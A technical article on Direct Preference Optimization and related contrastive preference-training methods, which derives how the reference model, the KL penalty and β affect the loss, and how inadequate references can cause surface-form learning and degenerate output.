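# Contrastive preference training without an adequate reference distribution: surface-form learning and off-distribution degeneration

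## Preference pairs, reference models and the KL penalty

Contrastive preference training adjusts a language model using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has labelled as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The standard method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that several open models of 2025 still used DPO, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and LFM2, though he sees it as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

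DPO uses two language models: the policy, which is being trained, and the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The loss compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. Keeping a second model takes memory and effort, so some methods omit it, and developers who do keep one may use a model that has little to do with their data. What they lose by either choice depends on the reference model's mathematical role.

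### Probabilities of answers, probabilities of labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these along an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer. In practice one adds logarithms instead:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

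An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.4. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so long answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the total probability of the others, and the answers that gain may be ones nobody had in mind.

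Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to maximise the log-probability of those answers, token by token. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, describes SFT as turning a model that only continues text into one that answers questions.

Preference pairs carry a different kind of information. Lambert's sample pair asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains it; the rejected one mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Nothing in the label gives the size of the difference or the reason for it. To learn from such labels one needs a model of how they arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ depends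 on the difference:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability.

In classical RLHF, developers train a separate network, the reward model, by maximising the likelihood of the preference labels in the data. SFT also uses maximum likelihood, but it maximises the likelihood of the text itself. A model can predict every preference label correctly without assigning a realistic probability to any sentence.

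### Reward minus a charge for drifting

With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy to produce answers that score well. Left at that, the policy would go wherever the reward model errs in its favour. The objective therefore has a second term:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

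The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over answers sampled from the policy. If an answer has probability one in ten under the policy and one in a million under the reference, the log-ratio is 11.5. At β = 0.1, the penalty then subtracts 1.15 from the reward each time the policy produces that answer. An answer that the policy never produces adds no penalty, however common it is under the reference. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that SFT instead averages over the data, so its loss penalizes the model for every good answer that it fails to cover.

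The coefficient β determines how much reward justifies a given departure from the starting model (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022). Penalizing this departure predates RLHF on language models. Jaques and colleagues used the idea in 2017 under the name "conservative fine-tuning". Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the reference model acts as a language prior, encoding what ordinary text looks like, which the reward model need not do.

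The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form. Write the KL divergence as an expectation, divide through by −β, and the maximisation becomes the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence too if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that, at the price of a term $-\log Z(x)$ which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimum is

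$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by the exponential of reward over β, then normalises the results. In an invented example with three possible answers, the reward model mistakenly gives gibberish the highest score.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.2 | Optimum, β = 1, reference gives each answer one third |
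|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 60% | 80% | 3% | 11% |
| Vague | 0 | 39.9% | 19% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| Gibberish | 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 97% | 84% |

When β = 1, the reference's probability of one in a thousand for gibberish is low enough to suppress the mistake. The mistake dominates if β is lowered to 0.2, or if β stays at 1 but the reference does not make gibberish improbable. The protection therefore comes from the product of two factors, the strength of the penalty and how improbable the reference makes gibberish. A full-strength penalty towards a poor reference gives little protection.

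### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can read the formula for the optimum backwards. If a reward determines its best policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it would be best. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels:

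$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The reward model has dropped out. What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and to maximise the likelihood of the labels, exactly as one would for a reward model. This is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s_\theta(y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

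The implicit reward of an answer, $s_\theta(y)$, is β times the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups the four log-probabilities for a pair by model instead of by answer. The policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and the reference margin $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. If the policy gives the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −40 and −42, and the reference gives them −41 and −41.5, the margins are 2 and 0.5. The relative margin is then 1.5, and at β = 0.1 the model predicts the label with probability 54%. If the policy starts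 as a copy of the reference, this probability starts at 50% for every pair.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this rewriting loses no expressive power. Every pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows corresponds to some policy, provided that the reference gives every answer a probability above zero. Language models formally meet this condition, but even a probability of $10^{-300}$ satisfies it. The theorem also shows only which rewards the formula can express, so it doesn't establish which policy a finite set of pairs will produce.

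DPO and RLHF share an optimum, but RLHF samples new answers throughout training and measures the divergence on them. Lambert recounts that the first RLHF work on language models, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, set a target divergence and used a controller to raise or lower β to maintain it. DPO doesn't sample answers or measure the divergence during training. Lambert calls its final KL distance "static" because the dataset and the chosen β determine it, with no correction during training.

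### The reference as denominator and as sampler

The DPO loss divides the policy's probability for each answer by the reference model's probability for the same answer. An answer's implicit reward is therefore positive only if training has raised its probability above that starting value.

The recipe in the DPO paper also uses the reference to generate the training data, a role that doesn't appear in the formula. Developers are meant to sample both answers of every pair from the reference and have people label them before training. If they do this, the reference gives realistic probabilities to all the answers in the data, because it produced them, and the answers are like those the policy produces when training starts.

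Even in the original DPO paper, the reference model generated the preference pairs in only one of three experiments. To generate positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on reviews, sampled four continuations from it for each of 25,000 openings, and used a sentiment classifier to form six preference pairs per opening. For summaries of Reddit posts, they reused human labels on the output of a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used a public Anthropic dataset whose answers came from a large unidentified model, so they could not use that model as the reference.

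When the model that generated the answers is unavailable, "Direct Preference Optimization" recommends fitting a model to the chosen answers by ordinary maximum likelihood before contrastive training, then using it as both the reference and the starting point of the policy. The paper does this for dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, a small pre-trained model. The step is meant to reduce the distribution shift between the true sampler and the reference used in the loss. Without it, Pythia is a model of general text. Its probabilities for two chatbot answers would reflect how far each one differs from web prose, and the loss would use those differences as its baseline.

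The reasoning is sensible, but the paper contains no run without this step, so we can't tell how much the step contributes. The fitted reference is also only a partial substitute for the unknown sampler, because it was fitted only to the chosen answers and the sampler wrote the rejected ones too.

Current datasets have moved further from the original recipe. Lambert notes that most DPO training now relies on labels from a strong model. Olmo 3's developers took chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Because the two answers in each pair came from different models, no reference model could match their source exactly.

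### Inadequate references and the failures in question

An adequate reference model assigns realistic probabilities to fluent text and is close to the distribution the preference pairs came from. A reference model can be inadequate in three ways.

- A *missing* reference is one that the loss does not contain at all, as in the reference-free methods SimPO and ORPO, or one that gives every answer the same probability.
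- A *weak* reference is a poor model of language. A tiny or barely trained network, whose probabilities hardly separate a good sentence from a scrambled one, would be an example.
- A *mismatched* reference may be an excellent model of the wrong text, such as a model of legal prose for pairs of casual chat. It can also fit the policy badly: Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a stronger reference improved DPO only when it was similar to the model in training.

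A reference model can disagree with the preference labels without being weak in this sense, because its role is to make gibberish improbable, and the labels identify the better answer. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, for three models built on Llama-3-8B. Even the best of them, which had already been through preference training, gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. They treat such pairs as a defect that the loss should correct for. But when both answers are fluent, a good language model has no particular reason to favour the better one, and raw log-probabilities also penalise longer answers.

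An inadequate reference might lead to two kinds of failure. The first is surface-form learning, in which the model picks up the tokens, length or format that happen to separate chosen from rejected answers, instead of what makes the chosen ones better. For example, if the chosen answers are more accurate but also happen to nearly all begin with "Certainly", the model can predict many of the labels by raising the probability of that word. It may then open every answer with "Certainly" and be no more accurate than before. A similar, well-known problem in RLHF is verbosity, where reward models score longer answers higher and policies become long-winded.

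Off-distribution degeneration is broken or unwanted output on text that the preference pairs do not cover. For example, a model trained only on English pairs about cooking might still write good recipes but repeat one line endlessly when a user asks for a letter in French. A Manning book chapter on regularisation lists repeated text, language switching and floods of special characters among the signs of over-optimisation.

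The DPO paper prints two Reddit summaries that degenerate into repetitions of the word "when". They come from the unlikelihood baseline, though readers can easily mistake them for the output of DPO without a reference. The baseline raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, but it has neither a reference model nor DPO's weighting of each pair by how wrongly the model orders it. Rafailov and colleagues blame the unconstrained lowering for the degeneration. The samples show that contrastive training can wreck a model, but they cannot isolate the effect of the reference because the weighting is missing too.

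An adequate reference still matters in contrastive training, even though some recent reinforcement learning recipes have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and the Kimi models, which are trained to use tools over many steps, were trained without the penalty, and that his own group dropped it for a terminal agent after finding that a small penalty made collapses milder but lowered reward. Those recipes, however, sample answers from the policy throughout training and mostly score them with automatic checks, so a policy that drifts into nonsense soon earns a low reward. Training on a fixed set of pairs has no such feedback. Apart from the effect of the starting weights, DPO can constrain the policy on other text only through the reference, which enters the loss only at the two answers in each pair.

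## Derivations: what remains of the loss when the reference is constant, weak or mismatched

The DPO loss on a pair, $\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, depends on the reference model only through the reference margin $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write this margin as a separate term inside the loss. Statisticians call such a term an offset, a known quantity that enters the prediction for each case but is not fitted. Replacing the reference model changes only the offsets. A developer can compute one offset per pair before training and then delete the reference model.

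The reference margins, one number per pair, carry little information about the reference model. Suppose a second reference makes both answers in every pair $e^{50}$ times less likely than the first does, and puts the freed probability on gibberish. The margins are unchanged, so training from the same starting weights produces the same policy with either reference.

### DPO always fits the labels by maximum likelihood

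Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as a binary prediction problem. The input is a prompt with two answers, and the output is the answer that a judge prefers. If judges prefer $y_w$ with probability $p$, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted log-odds equal the true log-odds, which is a standard fact about logistic losses. For DPO this means

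$$\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_\theta=\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Margins are measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms; one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. If 80% of judges prefer the chosen answer, the log-odds are 1.39. At β = 0.1, the best policy margin is 13.9 nats above the reference margin. The best policy margin is therefore 13.9 nats if the reference is neutral on the pair, and 3.9 nats if the reference margin is −10.

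This argument does not require a good reference. DPO maximises the likelihood of the labels in every case, so it is imprecise to say that it turns into maximum likelihood on the labels when the reference is removed. The reference determines which policy corresponds to a given set of label probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss without a reference can still express every pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Developers who drop the reference lose no ability to fit the labels, and they can't judge from a good fit whether their reference was adequate.

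Wills and colleagues also show what a good fit guarantees. They define contextual preference accuracy as how often the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with the reference. This accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 keeps it within about 14 percentage points of the best. The bound holds for any reference. But the accuracy only measures changes in the ratio of the two probabilities, and they warn that the preferred answer may still be the less probable one, or that both answers may have become less probable.

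### Text likelihood comes in only with an added loss

Two policies can have the same label likelihood but very different text likelihoods. Suppose one policy gives the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −40 and −42, and another gives them −140 and −142. Both have a margin of 2, so DPO assigns them the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer would assign them losses of 40 and 140. The second policy will practically never write the chosen answer, but the preference loss does not penalize this.

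Several reference-free methods add a likelihood loss on the chosen answer. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write the ORPO loss as the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer plus a weighted contrast between the odds of the two answers. Contrastive Preference Optimization, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024 for machine translation, combines the constant-reference loss with a likelihood loss on the chosen text. The added term keeps raising the probability of every token in the chosen answer even after the policy has separated the pair. It therefore constrains the absolute probability of the chosen answers, which the contrast leaves free.

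SimPO has no text likelihood. It divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length and subtracts a fixed margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

No reference model could produce SimPO's γ, although it looks like an offset. A reference margin changes sign when the two labels are swapped, whereas SimPO subtracts γ whichever answer the judge chose. The probabilities the formula gives the two possible labels therefore add up to less than one, so SimPO is not strictly a maximum-likelihood fit.

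*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) keeps the reference as a source of text but drops it from the contrast. The proposed loss has two terms: $\log(1+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x))$, which is the constant-reference loss at β = 1, and the text likelihood of answers sampled from the reference. By the formula above, the contrastive term is minimized when the margin equals the judges' log-odds, so an answer that 80% of judges prefer becomes four times as probable as its rival. With β = 0.1 and still no reference in the contrast, the same labels would make it about a million times as probable.

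### The reference changes the weight of an update

The gradient shows what the offset does during training. The reference has no trainable parameters, so its own derivative is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=-\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label, so it always lies between 0 and 1. For a single pair, therefore, no reference can reverse the update or point it towards a third answer. But a training step sums the updates from many pairs, and the reference determines how much each pair counts, so it can change the direction of the whole step.

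The bracket does not contain the reference. If two answers begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel. From the first difference onwards, every token enters the bracket, whether or not it makes the answer better. An excellent reference can give such a pair less weight, but it cannot separate the useful tokens from the incidental ones. SimPO's division by length does alter the bracket, because it scales the two gradients by different amounts.

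### A constant reference amounts to an entropy bonus

If the reference gives every answer the same probability, all reference margins are zero and the loss on a pair becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$. The corresponding RLHF objective follows from the definition of KL divergence. With $N$ possible answers, each of probability $1/N$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\log N=\log N-H(\pi)$$

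where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Charging for KL divergence from a constant reference is the same as paying a bonus for entropy.

Liu and colleagues reach this result from the other end. They start with the objective

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

and repeat the steps of the DPO derivation. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

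The remaining steps lead to exactly the loss without a reference. Researchers in reinforcement learning know this setting as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

In theory, dropping the reference from DPO still leaves some regularisation, in the form of an entropy bonus. Raheja and Pochhi point out that without any regularisation, the best policy would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. The entropy bonus prevents this by spreading probability over strings of tokens, but under the formula $e^{r/\beta}$, a garbled string is as likely as a fluent answer with the same reward.

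There are also far more garbled strings than fluent ones. As a rough illustration, suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, of which about 50 would continue a fluent answer acceptably at each position. Among strings of 20 tokens, one in $10^{60}$ is then fluent. For the optimum to put even half its probability on the fluent strings, their reward must exceed that of the garbled ones by β times 138, which is 13.8 at β = 0.1. Given that gap, a Bradley-Terry judge would pick the garbled answer about once in a million comparisons. For answers of 200 tokens, the required gap is ten times larger.

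Length is also a problem, because a uniform distribution over answers exists only if answers have a maximum length, and 99.998% of the strings within any such limit are exactly that long. If rewards were equal, the optimal policy would almost always write until it reached the limit.

This derivation describes the optimum over all possible strings. A real run starts from a fluent model and makes only a few passes over the data, so it may stop very far from that optimum. The derivation shows that the loss itself does not push the model towards fluency. Any fluency that remains comes from the starting weights or from a reward that happens to generalise sensibly to text outside the pairs.

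### Weak references and the role of length

A model that gives every *token* the same probability is not a constant reference in this sense, because an answer's log-probability then depends on its length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token has a log-probability of −10.8, so the reference margin is −10.8 times the number of tokens by which the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one.

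The two kinds of uniform reference lead to opposite weights. Suppose the policy gives tokens an average log-probability of −1, a plausible value for fluent text, and the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one. The policy margin is then −20 and the token-level reference margin is −216, so the relative margin is 196. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, all three margins change sign. At β = 0.1 the weights are as follows.

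| Chosen answer | Reference gives every answer the same probability | Reference gives every token the same probability | Reference is a copy of the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens longer | 0.88 | 0.000000003 | 0.50 |
| 20 tokens shorter | 0.12 | almost 1 | 0.50 |

With a constant reference, early training gives most weight to pairs whose chosen answer is longer, while with the token-level reference it gives almost all the weight to pairs whose chosen answer is shorter. A copy of the starting policy weights both kinds of pair equally at the start. A poor reference can therefore steer training towards a surface feature by changing how much weight each pair gets, even though the direction of each pair's update stays the same.

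A reference between these extremes contributes whatever regularities of text it captures. A unigram model, which captures only word frequencies, assigns the same probability to a sentence and a random shuffle of its words. The optimum $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ therefore also makes them equally likely unless their rewards differ. Such a reference discourages rare words but does not discourage ungrammatical text.

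Liu and colleagues analyse a reference that is a competent model of language but ignores the prompt. They begin with a different implicit reward: how probable the prompt is given the answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)-\log p(y)$$

The prompt's probability cancels between the two answers, and $\log p(y)$ replaces the reference term. The result is DPO with an unconditional language model as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Gibberish is improbable at the optimum, as it would be with an adequate reference. But a well-written answer to some other question is no less probable under this reference than an answer to the question asked, so only the reward can keep the policy on topic.

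### A small β removes the reference from the gradient

The offset enters the weight multiplied by β. As β approaches zero with the margins held fixed, the weight tends to one half for every pair, and the reference drops out of the gradient even though the code still loads it:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\;\approx\;-\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

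The factor β in front makes the gradient small, but not necessarily the steps, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients. Training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one with the same weight for every pair, as in the unlikelihood baseline that degenerated in the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues.

The approximation holds until the margins become comparable to 1/β. At β = 0.01, the weight is still 0.27 at a relative margin of 100 nats, where the policy has changed the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about $10^{43}$. The weight falls to 0.05 only at 294 nats. At β = 0.1, the weight at 100 nats would be 0.00005, and the pair would have had little effect on training since well before that margin.

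Hu and colleagues study the DPO optimum at the limits of β, assuming that judges disagree at least occasionally about every pair and that the data cover all the answers the reference can produce. The optimum returns to the reference as β grows without limit, and it puts all the probability on the single best answer as β approaches zero. As in the earlier example with gibberish, a lower β weakens the reference's influence. If the reference makes one answer 10 nats less probable than another, the optimum favours the less probable answer only when its reward is higher by more than 1 at β = 0.1, or by more than 0.1 at β = 0.01.

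The reference has the greatest possible influence on a pair's weight when β is very large. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss divided by β then approaches $\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\Delta_\theta)$. A pair has full weight while the policy margin is below the reference margin and no weight once the policy margin exceeds it.

### Unanimous labels have no finite optimum

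The formula for the best policy margin contains $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is infinite if $p=1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that when judges always prefer the same answer in a pair, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives the rejected answer probability zero, however strong the KL penalty is. The loss for such a pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, keeps falling towards zero as the policy margin grows, and no finite $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives it a minimum.

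Preference datasets usually record unanimous preferences, even though true unanimity among people may be rare. If 80% of judges prefer an answer and three of them label the pair, all three will choose that answer 51% of the time. Most datasets have a single label per pair, so the observed preference is always 100%. Hu and colleagues show that in this case the minimisers of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference for any value of β, and that the same holds for a wider family of losses built on other divergences. On such data, these losses therefore have the same minimisers whether the reference is adequate or missing.

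The reference still affects the path of training. At β = 0.1, the weight of a pair falls to 0.01 when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by 46 nats, and training on that pair almost stops. This happens at a policy margin of 36 nats if the reference margin is −10, and at 56 if it is +10. Raheja and Pochhi remark that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum and not during optimisation. With one label per pair, the loss has no finite optimum, so any closeness to the reference comes from where and when training slows down.

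RLHF with a separate reward model seems less prone to this divergence, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to the reward model not fitting the labels completely. Developers regularise the reward model, so its rewards stay finite, and a finite reward difference $\Delta r$ gives the policy a finite margin of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$. DPO has no separate stage at which to stop the rewards from growing. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on the reward model being regularised, since the rewards of an unregularised model fitted to the same labels would also diverge.

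Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss by a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At β = 0.1, IPO gives a pair with one label a target 5 nats above the reference margin, and the loss rises again if the policy overshoots. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this as the reason IPO keeps the policy's ratios near those of the reference, while the minimiser of DPO's empirical loss does not. The reference therefore has a lasting effect, but still only on the ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that controlling the ratio within a pair does not keep the probability of either answer near its value under the reference. Both log-probabilities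 can each fall by 100 nats without changing the IPO loss.

### When the reference favours the rejected answer

A mismatched reference can have large margins of the wrong sign. If a pair has a reference margin of −10 and the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the policy margin also starts at −10. The table gives the pair's weight as the policy margin rises, with this reference and with a constant one.

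| Policy margin | β = 0.1, reference margin −10 | β = 0.1, constant reference | β = 0.01, reference margin −10 | β = 0.01, constant reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

At a policy margin of −2, the policy still gives the rejected answer about seven times the probability of the chosen one. Yet the weight at β = 0.1 has dropped to 0.31, because the policy's margin is 8 nats higher than the reference's. Without the reference, the weight would be 0.55. Yuan and colleagues use the term "premature satisfaction" for this shrinking of the update once the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still prefers the rejected answer.

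Their numerical example uses β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, which gives a weight of 0.12. At β = 0.1, the same margins would give 0.45, only slightly below the starting value of 0.5. The effect is strong only if β times the reference margin is well below −1. Long answers can easily meet this condition, since their log-probabilities may differ by 100 nats or more. With a reference margin of −100 and β = 0.1, the weight is 0.00005 when the policy becomes neutral.

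Yang and colleagues describe the same region, between the reference margin and zero, as a space in which policies can become trapped. For pairs with one label, "trapped" is too strong in the moderate case. The weight there is 0.27, more than half the pair's starting weight, and it never reaches zero, so further training would move the policy across the region. In the case of −100, the word is fair for any realistic amount of training.

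Whether the slowing is premature depends on how the policy will be used. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy's own ranking should be right because users receive text from the policy alone. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces any negative reference margin with zero, so every pair on which the reference favours the rejected answer gets the weight in the constant-reference column. For those pairs, the method also has the drawbacks of a missing reference. As with SimPO's γ, the clipped offset does not simply change sign when the labels are swapped, so the loss is no longer the likelihood of the labels under a single model.

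The reason to keep the offset is that judges may disagree. If a share $p$ of judges prefers the chosen answer, the two kinds of label push the policy margin in opposite directions, and the expected push is proportional to $p-\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. With $p$ = 60%, β = 0.1 and a reference margin of −10, the expected push is zero at a policy margin of −5.9. Training leaves the margin there because a slight majority does not outweigh the reference's strong preference, which is the compromise that the KL-penalised objective specifies.

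A mismatched reference may also be excellent on some prompts and poor on others, and the same β applies to all of them. Suppose that on one prompt the reference already prefers the better answer four to one, matching the 80% of judges who prefer it. DPO adds $\frac1\beta\log 4$ to a log-ratio that was already correct, and at β = 0.1 the ratio becomes about four million to one. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, a loss of this type that improves the policy where the reference is poor must move it away from the ideal where the reference was perfect. Their ideal is a policy that reproduces the judges' proportions. If the goal is only to give the better answer every time, a ratio of four million to one is not a problem.

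### Equivalence with RLHF does not depend on the sign of the margin

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about mismatched references. They argue that the derivation of DPO silently assumes that the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

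for every pair in the data, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward. If a reference violates this, they conclude, DPO pursues relative advantage over the reference while RLHF pursues absolute alignment with human preferences.

The pair from the last example, with a reference margin of −10, violates this condition. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.405, so at β = 0.1 the reference margin would have to be above −4.05. By Yang and colleagues' own formula, the RLHF optimum has a margin of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$, or −5.95. The DPO optimum, from the logistic fit, has a margin of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds equal the reward difference, so this margin is also −5.95, and both optima favour the rejected answer by the same amount.

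The derivation of DPO does not depend on the sign of the policy margin. It substitutes an expression for a difference in rewards, and that difference is positive whenever judges favour the chosen answer, even if the policy margin is negative. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that the two optima coincide under the Bradley-Terry model, without conditions on the reference margin. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would produce a policy that prefers the rejected answer, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. That is hard to reconcile with the description of RLHF as pursuing absolute alignment.

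The theorem gives a threshold for how strongly a reference must disfavour an answer before the KL-penalised optimum, and DPO with it, ranks the pair against the judges' preference. This limits what anyone can achieve by keeping a policy close to a bad reference. A developer who needs the chosen answer to rank higher has to change the objective. Yang and colleagues do this in Constrained Preference Optimization by adding a constraint on the policy margin itself.

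DPO and RLHF can produce different policies for other reasons. With one label per pair, DPO's margin grows without limit, while a regularised reward model leads to a finite margin. DPO therefore favours the chosen answer more than RLHF does, which is the reverse of the failure that Yang and colleagues describe.

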